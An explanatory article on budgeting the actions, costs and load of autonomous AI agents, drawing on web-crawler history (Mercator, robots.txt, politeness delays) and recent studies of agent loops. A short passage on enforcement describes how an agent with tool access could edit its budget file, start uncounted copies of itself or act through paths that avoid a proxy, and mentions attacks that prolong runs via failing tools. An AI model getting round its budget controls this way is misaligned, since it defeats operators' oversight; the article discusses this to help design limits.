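# Budgets on the actions and resources of autonomous agents

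## What is an agent's footprint, and what can a budget count?

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents today run on a language model. They search the web, edit files, run commands, send messages and buy things, often for hours with nobody watching. A budget is a limit on some countable part of that activity, such as dollars, minutes, requests or deletions. Operators set budgets because an agent acts faster than a person can check its work, so it may repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

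The idea predates language models. Crawlers, which download web pages and follow their links, have had limits on how many pages they fetch and how often they send requests since the 1990s. In the same decade, network engineers wrote down exact rules for how much traffic one sender could put on a shared line, and one of those rules now governs access to commercial AI models.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and gives it tools, which are outside functions such as a search, a command line or a database. *How the agent loop works*, from the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the loop. The program sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The program runs the calls, adds the results to the conversation and sends it back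 to the model. Each round trip is a turn. In the documentation's example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests and reports in plain text that they all pass. The program stops there because that last reply contains no tool call.

The basic loop ends only when the model's output signals that the work is finished, which may happen too early or too late. A request like "improve this codebase" has no obvious last step, and a test that fails at random can lead the agent to try again. Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, a tutorial on Anthropic's hosted agents, that an unattended agent has "no natural stopping point on cost". Outsiders can also prolong a run. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe attacks in which a tool keeps returning errors or timeouts and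 the agent keeps retrying. Anthropic's software has settings for the maximum number of turns and the maximum cost, but both default to "No limit".

The cost of a run also grows faster than its number of turns. Providers bill text by the model token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the program usually resends the whole conversation at every turn. Suppose each turn adds k tokens. The nth request then carries about nk tokens, and n requests together carry k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2. With k = 2,000, ten turns send 110,000 tokens and a hundred turns send 10.1 million, so ten times as many turns send about ninety times as much input. Real bills grow more slowly, because programs summarise old turns and providers charge less for cached text, but each turn still costs more the longer an agent stays stuck.

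### What the agent consumes

An agent's footprint is everything it uses up, puts load on or changes. The agent's own consumption is the easiest part to count, since the operator pays for it and most of the meters already exist. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, tracks resources including model calls, tool calls, bytes read and written, processor time and peak memory.

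Commercial products offer a shorter list. Docker's *Budget*, the software company's documentation for its own agent runner, gives the operator three fields:

- `max_cost`, the spend in US dollars;
- `max_tokens`, the running total of input and output tokens;
- `max_time`, the time the agents spend working.

One sample configuration stops a run at 50 cents, 100,000 tokens or ten minutes, whichever comes first. An operator who fills in none of the fields gets no limit. All three units measure consumption, not requests to a particular website or files deleted.

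Even simple units such as dollars and minutes leave things out. A model with no listed price, such as one the operator runs on a private machine, adds nothing to `max_cost` unless the operator supplies a price, even though it uses hardware and electricity. The dollar budget that Avilla demonstrates counts model tokens at list price, so it would not include a plane ticket the agent bought. `max_time` excludes the time the agent spends waiting while its user reads and types, which is sensible for limiting work but means the field cannot enforce a deadline.

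A budget of "100,000 tokens" means little until the operator knows how the tokens are counted. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a three-turn security audit in which the operator's program sends about 20,820 tokens of input and the model generates 15,000. A counter that adds input and output over every request would reach roughly 36,000. Anthropic's own countdown for the same run falls by 19,000, because it counts each piece of text once, however often the program resends it. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a third measure, which excludes input read from the cache. Under that measure, a customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can process ten million a minute if four fifths of the input is cached.

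Measuring what an agent consumes doesn't show how much progress it has made. An agent can use up its whole budget repeating the same steps, or finish the job with ten times the resources it needed. Chen and colleagues count the second outcome as a successful attack when an outsider has caused it, because the waste is itself the harm.

### The load on other people's systems

An agent that reads a thousand web pages uses some of its operator's tokens and some of the page owners' server capacity. The operator can count requests per second, connections open at once, bytes downloaded or records returned by a query. The number of requests is a poor measure of a server's work, because fetching a stored page counts the same as searching a large database, even though the fetch takes almost no work and the search may take a great deal.

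Model providers receive this load, and their limits show one way to deal with the problem. Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. On its Start tier, the limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, 2,000,000 input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. A customer who sends short questions of 500 tokens reaches the request and input limits at the same time. An agent that sends uncached conversations of 100,000 tokens reaches the input limit in twenty requests, so a limit on requests alone would barely restrict it.

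Most websites publish no such schedule, so an operator who wants to avoid burdening them has to guess how much load each request puts on the server. A single agent's budget also doesn't count requests from other people's agents. If a thousand agents each keep to one request a second, a popular server may still receive a thousand requests a second, and no single agent's count would show that total.

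### The changes it leaves behind

The rest of the footprint is whatever differs in the world after the run. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, lists purchases, emails sent, files deleted, outside documents modified, permissions expanded, and work handed to further agents. It counts all of these as side effects, and even includes generating tokens. It is more helpful here to define a side effect more narrowly, as a change that the task did not call for.

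A program can count every item on that list, provided it counts at the right level. One command-line tool call can delete a directory of ten thousand files, but a budget that counts tool calls would record one action. The larger problem is that a count gives every change the same weight. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of a customer database each count as one deletion. The count also doesn't show whether anyone can reverse a change or whether the user wanted it, and a hundred deletions may be what the user asked for.

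*Agent libOS* similarly separates quantity from permission. Its budgets limit how much permitted work may run but do not grant permission. In this design, if the bookkeeping fails after an agent has acted on the outside world, the bookkeeping cannot undo the action. Chen and colleagues exclude outside effects that their system cannot observe.

The three parts overlap. An agent that submits a web form uses tokens, puts load on a server and leaves a record, so one action may need to count against several budgets.

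### Caps, rates and alerts

Whatever its unit, a limit has to cover a chosen period. A total cap limits use over a whole task or session and does not renew by itself, while a rate limit restricts use per unit of time, so the allowance returns as time passes. When something goes wrong, a total cap of 100 deletions lets an agent make all 100 in the first minute. A limit of ten an hour prevents that but allows 1,680 deletions over an unattended week. Some limits fall in between. Anthropic's Start tier, for example, has a $500 spending cap that renews each calendar month, which works as a total cap for a two-day job and as a slow rate limit for an agent that runs all year.

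The other choice is what happens at the limit. A hard cap makes the system refuse further use, though the bill can still run somewhat past the cap. An alert notifies someone while the agent keeps running, so it protects the operator only if a person reads it and acts in time. That is an unsafe assumption for an agent that runs at night. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes five levels of maturity. The second has basic alerts, and the third has automatic cutoffs per reasoning cycle, task and day. At the fourth, the operator slows an overspending agent down before resorting to a shutdown.

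### The token bucket

The usual rule for a rate limit is the token bucket, which Anthropic uses for its own service. Its tokens have nothing to do with model tokens; they are permits, each good for one action. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* defines the rule with two numbers, a capacity b and a refill rate r:

1. The bucket starts full, with b tokens.
2. New tokens arrive steadily at rate r. Once the bucket holds b, any further tokens are lost.
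3. Each action removes one token. If the bucket does not hold a whole token, the action breaks the limit and the bucket stays as it was.

The bucket holds at most b tokens at the start of any period of length t, and at most rt more arrive before it ends. Each action uses one token, so the agent can take at most b + rt actions in that period. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997), an internet standard, sets the same bound on network traffic over every time period, counting bytes instead of actions.

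In theory, the rule works just as well for deletions. If b = 20 and r = 10 an hour, the agent can delete 20 files at once, which empties the bucket, and then one more every six minutes. In eight hours it can delete at most 20 + 10 × 8 = 100 files.

| Period | Most deletions the bucket permits |
|---|---|
| At once | 20 |
| 1 hour | 30 |
| 8 hours | 100 |
| 24 hours | 260 |
| 1 week | 1,700 |

An agent that has deleted nothing all night starts the morning with only 20 tokens, because the bucket never holds more than that. A simpler counter that allows 30 deletions in each clock hour is not equivalent, because it would permit 30 at 10:59 and another 30 at 11:00, while the bucket permits only 20 in those two minutes.

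The capacity b limits how much damage an agent can do in one burst, before a person could react, and the rate r limits how fast damage accumulates if a mistake goes unnoticed. Because b + rt grows without end, an operator who wants a cap on the total has to add it separately. The textbook chapter also combines a small bucket that refills quickly, to limit bursts, with a large one that refills slowly, to limit the average rate.

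It lists three ways to treat traffic over the limit: delay it, drop it, or let it through with a mark. For an agent, these correspond to making the action wait, refusing it, or allowing it and flagging it for later review, which is the same as an alert.

### Where a limit can sit

The easiest place to set a limit is in the agent's instructions. OpenAI asks that an agent and its user agree on a scope for the task, recorded in fields such as `allowed_tools`, `latest_time` and `max_cost`, with a timer after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope. Anthropic's task budgets show the model a running countdown, which the documentation calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Such limits depend on the judgement they are supposed to check, so a model that miscounts, forgets or misreads its instructions can overrun them. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models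 often exceeded tight budgets set in their prompts. However, the platform can also read OpenAI's fields and enforce them from outside the model.

Docker's three fields and Anthropic's two settings sit one step further out, in the program that runs the loop. Ordinary code does the counting, so the model's arithmetic no longer matters. But the agent's tools may reach that program. An agent with a command line may be able to edit the configuration file, or start a second copy of itself that the first one's counter doesn't include. In Docker's system, each new session begins with a fresh budget. An agent could exceed its budget this way by accident if it splits a large job into separate runs to save time.

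A proxy is a separate program through which the agent's requests must pass. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the proxy, which they call a gateway, controls access to the models and tools, and the agent has no credentials of its own to bypass it. Before each model call, the proxy calculates the most tokens the call could use, and afterwards it records how many the call did use. Separate limits cover the number of calls, the time each may take and the size of the results. The agent's mistakes cannot alter the proxy's records, but they can still do harm through any path that avoids the proxy, such as a command run on a machine with its own internet connection and a saved password. Chen and colleagues assume that no such path exists.

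The provider of a service, such as model access, email delivery or a website, can also refuse requests. The agent has no access to the provider's counter, so the agent's errors cannot change the count. But a provider can count only the use of its own service, and often only the total for a customer's account. A monthly cap for an organisation will not stop one agent from using up everyone's share in the first two days. For this reason, Avilla's session budget, which Anthropic enforces on a single run, is meant to work alongside the account-wide limits.

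## How do crawlers cope with link spaces that never end?

Like the agent loop, a crawler stops only when it runs out of work, which is a weakness because the web can supply work without end. In *Mercator*, Heydon and Najork (1999) describe this problem and their defences against it in the crawler they built at the computer company Compaq. Developers of AI agents have since arrived at close equivalents of several of those defences, and they too have had trouble with the cases the defences miss.

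### The crawling algorithm

The crawler begins with a list of seed addresses. Its designers call the list of addresses still to visit the frontier. The program then repeats five steps:

1. Take an address off the frontier.
2. Look up which machine hosts it.
3. Download the document.
4. Extract the links and write each one as a full address.
5. Add each of these to the frontier, unless the crawler has met it before.

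Step 5 keeps the crawler from looping endlessly. If page A links to page B and B links back to A, the crawler downloads each of them once. Each address enters the frontier at most once, so crawling a web of N addresses takes at most N downloads and must end. This argument works only if N is finite. Heydon and Najork point out that the web holds a finite number of stored documents but an infinite number of addresses that return something.

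### Where the extra addresses come from

Many documents have aliases, or more than one address. In 1999 coke.com and cocacola.com led to the same machine, so every document on it had at least three addresses, one under each domain name and one under the machine's IP address. Two paths on one server may also lead to the same file, and other servers may hold copies of it.

Some sites track a visitor by writing a code, called a session identifier, into every link on the page. When the code expires, the site issues a new one, which changes every link. If the codes last an hour and a crawler needs three hours to cover the site, the crawler will never finish, because a full set of new addresses appears before it has worked through the old ones.

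Gomes and Silva (2007) describe several more causes in *The Viúva Negra crawler*, their report on four years of running a crawler for a Portuguese search engine and web archive. A server may let visitors sort a list of files by four columns in either direction, which gives the same list eight addresses. A folder called "spider" that is a shortcut to the top of the site produces /spider/, /spider/spider/ and so on. Some domains accept any name in front of them, so a crawler can keep finding new "sites" there.

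Generated pages are the hardest case, because the server creates each one on request and the content may be different every time. In an online calendar, for example, each month's page may link to the next month. A crawler that downloads the page for December 2026 finds a link to January 2027 and adds this new address to the frontier. The January page then links to February. Each download removes one address from the frontier and adds another, so the frontier never empties. At one page every two seconds, the crawler would download 43,200 monthly pages in a day and reach the year 5626.

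A crawler trap, as Heydon and Najork define it, is a URL or set of URLs that keeps a crawler going indefinitely. Many traps are accidental, like the calendar. Some site owners build them on purpose, either to catch the crawlers that spammers use to collect email addresses or to raise their own site's position in search results.

### Mercator's defences

Mercator first puts each address into a standard form. It looks up the host's official name, or uses the host's lowest numeric address if there is no official name, and adds the default port number if the link omits it. This merges coke.com with cocacola.com. It can also merge unrelated sites that share a server if the hosting company hasn't given each one an official name.

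The crawler then checks whether it has seen the address before by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the address, and looking it up in a table kept mostly on disk. The Internet Archive's crawler used a more compact table that occasionally identified a new address as already seen, so the crawler never fetched that page. Mercator's design avoids that error. Neither of these steps stops the crawler from following the calendar endlessly, because each month has its own address.

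After downloading a document, Mercator computes its 64-bit fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of everything it has already fetched. If it finds a match, it drops the document and does not follow its links, which avoids all the downloads those links would have led to. Heydon and Najork rely on this check to limit the duplication that session identifiers cause. The check works only if the copies are identical. A page that prints the time of day or carries the new identifier in its own links counts as new, as does each month of the calendar.

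Two further limits apply to each document. A request times out after one minute, and by default Mercator accepts at most 1 MB. Heydon and Najork added the timeout because the standard Java software they started with had none, so a malicious server could hold up part of the crawler for ever. The size limit guards against documents that never end. Neither limit restricts how many documents a site can supply, and a small calendar page that arrives quickly stays well within both.

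The remaining option is to exclude traps by hand. Heydon and Najork write, "We know of no automatic technique for avoiding crawler traps." A site with a trap stands out because the crawler finds so many documents there, so a person can look at it and add it to a filter that Mercator checks before accepting an address. Until then, the trap does limited harm to the rest of the crawl, because only one of Mercator's hundreds of parallel workers downloads from any one server.

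In May 1999, Mercator made 77.4 million requests in eight days from a single machine. About 65.8 million succeeded, and 8.5% of those returned a document the crawler already had. Heydon and Najork expect that the share of duplicates would have been much higher without the fingerprint test, since copies tend to link to more copies. The 8.5% covers only exact duplicates, and nobody knows how many of the remaining 60 million documents were like the calendar's pages, which differ from one another but are useless.

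### What fixed limits catch and what they lose

Gomes and Silva tried to automate part of the operator's job. Their crawler checked for sites with abnormally high counts. When a site passed a threshold, the crawler stopped following links there but kept what it had downloaded. In the summer of 2005 it collected 10.2 million documents from the Portuguese web in eight days. Gomes and Silva then counted how often each limit had taken effect.

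| Limit | Setting | How often the crawl reached it | What it stops | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates per site | 10 | 1.6% of sites | Session identifiers, repeated error pages | New pages on a site with many copies |
| Addresses per site | 5,000 | 0.8% of sites | Generated pages that all differ | The rest of a large site |
| Depth in links | 5 | 11.3% of sites | Calendars, folders that contain themselves | Pages far from the home page |
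| Download time | 60 seconds | 0.4% of addresses | Stalled servers | Documents on slow servers |
| Size | 2 MB | 0.1% of addresses | Endless streams, such as online radio | The end of a long document |
| Address length | 200 characters | 1% of addresses | Addresses that keep growing | Pages with long but valid addresses |

The limit on duplicates worked best. Gomes and Silva looked at ten of the sites that exceeded it, and all ten contained traps. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a run of duplicates is direct evidence that the crawler is finding nothing new.

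The depth limit did much worse. It cut off more than a tenth of all sites, but Gomes and Silva visited a sample of them, found no connection with any trap, and concluded that the limit was too low. The limit would stop a crawler from following the calendar for more than five months. But a news site that lists ten articles per page, with a link to older ones, is also a long chain of pages. If the home page is the first list, a crawler limited to five links reaches the articles on five lists and misses everything after the fiftieth article. The crawler cannot tell from depth alone whether the next page holds an old news story or a calendar month thousands of years in the future.

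A limit on address length stops only the traps whose addresses keep growing. Each trip round the "spider" folder adds seven characters, so an address that starts at twelve characters passes 200 after about 26 trips. The calendar's addresses stay the same length for thousands of years, so the limit never affects them. Gomes and Silva do not report how many of the longer addresses they rejected led to useful pages.

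Gomes and Silva had more success with session identifiers when they dealt with the cause. In an earlier crawl of seven million pages, 27% of the addresses contained one. Sites were adding identifiers to links because the crawler refused cookies, the small files that sites normally use to recognise visitors. Once the crawler accepted cookies, the share fell to 3.5%. Obeying site owners' published instructions to crawlers also helped, since owners often use them to keep crawlers out of calendars. Gomes and Silva still kept a blacklist compiled by people and concluded that software alone could not detect some traps.

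### Agents that repeat themselves

An agent's tool call resembles a web address, and the result resembles the document at that address. Agents often repeat a call when they already have the result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted the test runs in which an agent made an identical call on three or more turns in a row. One model did so in 12.4% of its runs and another in 28.9%.

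These repeats are easy to catch. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector much like Mercator's address test. It computes a fingerprint from each tool call's name and arguments, keeps the last 20 fingerprints, and detects a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added it after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist. The existing step limits were too coarse to catch this.

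An agent sometimes has good reason to repeat a call, however. A coding agent runs the same tests before and after it edits a file, and it needs the second result. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, therefore require the result to match as well, which combines Mercator's address test with its content test. Let a_t be the call at step t and o_t its result, and let κ(a_t) be the call in a standard form that ignores spacing and the order of arguments. Step t is a loop if

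(κ(a_t), o_t) = (κ(a_i), o_i) for some earlier step i.

They applied this rule mainly to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 programming puzzles that it had to solve through tool calls. The agent looped in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the program summarised older steps to save space. Summarising is a little like erasing part of a crawler's table of addresses. In a separate test, the researchers deleted the record of the agent's latest call, and the agent repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was in place.

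Runs with loops also failed more often (85%) than runs without them (68%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the rates were 48% and 12%. Harder tasks may cause both the looping and the failures, so the gap doesn't prove that the loops caused the failures.

Detection turns out to be the easy part. Chen, Singh and colleagues tried several responses to a loop, all with summarised histories:

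| Response | Steps per task | Model tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.00 | 23,900 | 25.1% |
| Refuse the repeated call and return the old result | 14.71 | 24,900 | 25.3% |
| Remind the agent that it is stuck | 14.85 | 23,200 | 23.7% |
| End the run | 13.08 | 21,600 | 21.7% |
| Train the model on its own loops | 4.67 | 12,700 | 25.9% |

Refusing repeated calls saved the agent's operator nothing. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as before, and the model had to generate each call before the program could refuse it. A crawler needs only a table lookup to reject a known address. For an agent, a duplicate filter can reduce the load on other people's servers and prevent a second purchase or deletion, but the refused calls still count toward a limit on model tokens.

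Training reduced looping much more. The researchers took each looping call from the model's own runs, paired it with the next different call that was not a loop, and trained the model to prefer the second. The model then looped in 6.1% of tasks, took a third as many steps as before, and succeeded about as often. An operator who rents a model may not be able to retrain it this way.

Reminders worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetics software. It detects repeated calls and prompts the model to write its summary. The reminder fired 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. In the other two cases, the agent continued until it reached a cap on calls. These loops occurred mostly because the agents did not detect that they had finished, which is probably easier to fix than getting stuck partway through a task.

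### Calls that differ and achieve nothing

The agent's equivalent of the calendar is a series of different but useless calls, such as one hopeless search reworded twenty times. Exact matching misses it. Under a typical rule in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the program reminds the agent after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight if they keep failing. Any change to an argument resets the count. This suits an agent reading a long file one part at a time, but it also lets the reworded searches through. A rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) looks for a repeat anywhere within the last W steps, so it catches an agent that alternates between two calls, but it also needs an exact match.

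The obvious remedy, checking for calls that are merely similar, has the same problem as the depth limit. Chen, Singh and colleagues found near-duplicate calls in more than three quarters of tasks. When the full history was available, these calls were more common in tasks the agent solved than in tasks it failed. Stopping every agent that makes them would therefore interrupt much useful work.

George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, measured both missed cycles and false alarms. They built an agent that answers questions about the stock market, recorded 1,575 runs and labelled 57 of them as containing an unproductive cycle. One detector looked for sequences of steps that recurred unusually often in a run. It found 88% of the bad runs, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. Another compared the meaning of the results. It found 52 of the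 57 bad runs but raised 267 false alarms, largely because it rated tables of share prices as similar even when they belonged to different companies.

Using the first detector to pick out suspicious runs and the second to confirm them worked much better. The combination found 86% of the bad runs (about 49), and 62% of its alarms were correct, with about 30 false alarms. These figures come from one application, with thresholds chosen to give the best result on the same 1,575 runs, so the combination would probably do worse on a new application.

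*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, also works in two stages. The first treats clicks close together on the screen as the same action, and deliberately flags too many cases. The second gives the task, a screenshot and the recent steps to a language model, which judges whether the agent is really stuck. This is the same model that chose the actions, so it may repeat its own mistake.

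Other researchers measure what the agent has gained. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, studied seven agents that answer hard questions by searching a document collection. Most came close to their final accuracy after several searches and then kept going. In one example the answer was available at round 8 and the agent replied at round 23. The researchers calculate the novelty of each search as

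novelty = documents not seen before ÷ documents returned.

If a search returns five documents and the agent has already seen four, the novelty is 0.2. This turns Mercator's content test into a running score. Novelty alone would still miss the calendar, where every page is new and the score stays at 1. The method therefore also tracks how many of the question's requirements the agent has met and whether its searches are drifting away from the question. A separate program uses these scores to let the agent continue, redirect it or make it answer. On a standard set of research questions, this removed 14 searches on average, while accuracy rose by an average of 3%. Two of the seven agents improved gradually as they searched, so a fixed cap low enough to prevent the others' wasted searches would have made these two answer fewer questions correctly.

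Counting requirements works when a question has a clear list of them, but in open-ended work someone or something has to judge progress. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a strong language model to score each turn from 0 to 1. A word-for-word repeat of a failed action scores 1.0, and an old strategy with "only superficial variation" scores 0.6. Such a judge can recognise the reworded searches, but it adds to the cost of the run and its scores are subjective.

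The savings can be modest. *DynSTEER* (2026) has a rule that stops agents that keep acting without advancing the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the rule accounted for two thirds of the stopped runs but only 4.86 percentage points of an estimated total saving of 8.4%. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, it applied to about a quarter of the tasks and saved 4.53%.

All these detectors miss some cases, so an agent also needs a hard cap, but some agents have none. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool repeatedly with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. In an assistant published by the chip company Nvidia, the program responds to each empty reply by asking the model for "a real output", with no limit on retries. Other projects may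 limit an inner agent's turns but let an outer program restart that agent indefinitely. The search covered only faults visible in the code, so it could not find agents that run inside a properly capped loop but make no progress before reaching the cap.

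## How do crawlers limit the load they put on other people's servers?

A crawler that follows an endless calendar wastes its operator's bandwidth and keeps someone else's server busy. The site's owner never agreed to the crawl and may learn of it only when the site slows down. Crawler designers use the word "politeness" for limits on the load a crawler puts on the servers it visits. A polite crawl takes the operator longer, while most of the benefit goes to the site owners. But an impolite crawl can also cause trouble for the operator. Lee, Leonard and colleagues (2009) built a crawler at Texas A&M University, and their paper *IRLbot* mentions site owners who block crawlers, complain to the crawler's internet provider or threaten legal action.

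### The first rules for robots

Some of the earliest advice came from Martijn Koster, who ran a web server that crawlers, then usually called robots, visited regularly. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) points out that a robot can fetch hundreds of documents a minute and recommends a far slower pace, since a program has no need to hurry. He considers one document a minute much better than one a second, and one every five minutes better still.

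At one page a minute, a crawler needs about 69 days to copy a site of 100,000 pages. It can still collect pages quickly overall if it rotates among many servers, as Koster also recommends. He asks developers to skip files their robot cannot use, to avoid downloading unchanged pages again, and to check whether several addresses lead to the same machine.

Much of the remaining advice concerns accountability. A robot should send its name and its author's email address with its requests, so that a site owner can reach someone. The author should be able to make the robot skip a site, and should suspend it before going away for a few days. Many operators of AI agents would find the last requirement hard to accept, since they use agents to get work done unattended.

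### What robots.txt does

In 1994, after crawlers had overwhelmed his own site, Koster proposed a file in which site owners could list the parts that crawlers should avoid. Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* how search engines adopted the idea, which remained an informal convention for decades. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, made the protocol a proposed standard, RFC 9309, in 2022.

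The file always has the name robots.txt and sits at the top level of the site. A short one might contain these lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /calendar/
Allow: /calendar/today
```

A crawler uses the group of rules under its own name or, if there is none, the group marked with an asterisk. When several rules match an address, the longest one applies, so this file blocks the endless calendar but allows today's page. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file, normally for no more than 24 hours, so an owner whose server is failing can't count on a new rule taking effect right away.

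*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the text of the standard, also covers the case where the crawler cannot get a site's robots.txt file. If the server returns an error code between 400 and 499, such as "not found", the crawler may visit the whole site. If the code is between 500 and 599, which indicates a server fault, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the failure lasts a long time, for example 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. The difference makes sense because a missing file probably means that the owner wrote no rules, while a faulty server is a poor target for a crawl.

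The rules are requests that a crawler can ignore. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Anyone can read the file, so listing a page in it also reveals the page's location. An owner who needs to keep visitors out has to use a password or some other real barrier.

The standard also has no rule about speed, so a crawler could obey every line of the file above and still request a thousand permitted pages a second.

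### Requests to slow down

Many site owners add a line such as `Crawl-delay: 30` to robots.txt, which asks a crawler to wait 30 seconds between pages. RFC 9309 doesn't define this line. It allows crawlers to interpret extra lines but doesn't require them to, so a crawler can ignore the delay and still comply with the standard. The delay is also fixed, so one that suits the busiest hour of the week is needlessly long when the server is quiet.

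A server can also refuse requests as conditions change. Code 429, "Too Many Requests", means that the client has sent too many requests in a given time. Code 503, "Service Unavailable", means that the server cannot currently handle the request, often because of overload or maintenance. Either response may include a `Retry-After` header with a date or a number of seconds. A crawler that receives `Retry-After: 120` should wait two minutes before sending another request. If there is no such header, crawlers commonly double the wait after each refusal.

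These codes work only if the client acts on them. A client that retries immediately after every error adds requests when the server is least able to handle them.

An overloaded server may answer a request for robots.txt with status code 429 or 503, and the robots.txt standard handles the two differently. Read literally, it lets the crawler visit the whole site after a 429, because any code from 400 to 499 counts as a missing file. After a 503, the crawler must stay away. A careful designer makes the crawler wait in both cases.

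### How long to wait between pages

Most servers send no signal until they are overloaded, so a crawler must set its own pace. Heydon and Najork, the designers of the Mercator crawler, write that sending one server several requests at the same time was "considered socially unacceptable". A crawler with a single queue would do this constantly, because the links on a page tend to lead to other pages on the same site. Mercator gives each worker its own queue and assigns addresses to queues by host name, so only one worker contacts each server.

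This prevents simultaneous requests but does not limit the request rate. If a server returns each page in a twentieth of a second, a worker could request almost 20 pages a second until it has fetched the whole site.

The same two designers later added a pause. Najork and Heydon (2001), in *System and method for enforcing politeness while scheduling downloads*, a patent, describe a rule that the search engine AltaVista already used in its Scooter crawler. If the last download from a server took d seconds, the crawler waits C × d seconds before the next one, where C is a number that the operator chooses. The crawler then has a request open for at most this share of the time:

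d ÷ (d + Cd) = 1 ÷ (1 + C)

The share doesn't depend on d, so it is the same for fast and slow servers. Lee and colleagues say that Najork and Heydon's crawler uses a multiple of ten.

| Multiple C | Largest share of time with a request open | Wait after a 0.2-second download | Wait after a 3-second download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2 seconds | 30 seconds |
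| 100 | 1.0% | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |

If a server slows down under load, its downloads take longer, so the crawler waits longer without any signal from the owner. Najork and Heydon describe the 1% in the last row as the crawler's largest share of the server's load. This is only approximate, because download time is an imperfect measure of the server's work. A download may take long because the crawler's own connection is slow. The rule also bases each wait on the previous page's download time, so the crawler may start a slow database search only half a second after a page that took 0.05 seconds.

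IRLbot, the crawler from Texas A&M, needed stricter limits because it was so fast. In 2007 it downloaded nearly 6.4 billion pages in 41 days from a single machine. Earlier crawlers limited their visits to each site name, and one waited 30 seconds between pages. Lee and colleagues found that such a limit failed at hosting companies because they often put thousands of sites on one machine, which could not serve them all at once.

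Suppose one machine holds 10,000 sites, and a crawler requests a page from each of them every 40 seconds. The machine then receives 10,000 ÷ 40 = 250 requests a second, although no single site gets more than one visit every 40 seconds. IRLbot therefore used two limits for ordinary sites: at least 40 seconds between requests to the same host, and at least one second between requests to the same physical server, which it recognised by its IP address. (It shortened both delays for sites with a better reputation.)

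| Sites on the machine | Requests per second, host limit only | Requests per second, both limits | Time between visits to each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 40 seconds |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 seconds |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 250 | 1 | 2 hours 47 minutes |

The limit per host still matters, because without it a small site on its own machine could receive a request every second. The limit per server applies even to downloads of robots.txt, because otherwise the crawler might begin by requesting 10,000 of those files from one machine in a burst.

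A crawler's limit has to apply to each machine rather than each site name, because one machine can host many sites and their combined traffic can overload it. Counting requests by IP address only approximates this, since a large service may have many machines behind one address, and two machines with different addresses may depend on the same database. An AI agent with ten tools, each limited to one call a second, can send ten queries a second to a database that all ten tools use. A company with 500 agents would need one counter for each outside service, shared by all the agents. Even large companies may not track their crawlers this way. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, slides for an IETF meeting, Petrillo and Müller report that several teams in one company may download the same data, and that the company does not always know how much traffic it sends.

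Politeness limits slow a crawl when there are too few sites to rotate among. If IRLbot fetched one page per site every 40 seconds, it would need about 71,600 sites in rotation to sustain its average of 1,789 pages a second. Late in a large crawl, a few very large sites may hold most of the remaining addresses.

### The load from AI crawlers

Crawler operators chose all these delays themselves. The recent growth in AI crawling has put pressure on that voluntary arrangement, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published some of the clearest figures. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, and attributes most of the growth to programs that collect training data for AI models.

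Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Per page view, a bot caused roughly (65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4 times as much of that traffic as a human reader. This is because Wikimedia caches recently requested pages in data centres near its readers, and people tend to read the same popular articles. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anybody reads, which have to come from the core data centre. A delay between requests does not reduce this difference in load per page.

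The extra traffic also leaves less spare capacity for sudden demand. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article was viewed more than 2.8 million times in a day, which Wikimedia could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues write that such a surge should not have caused problems.

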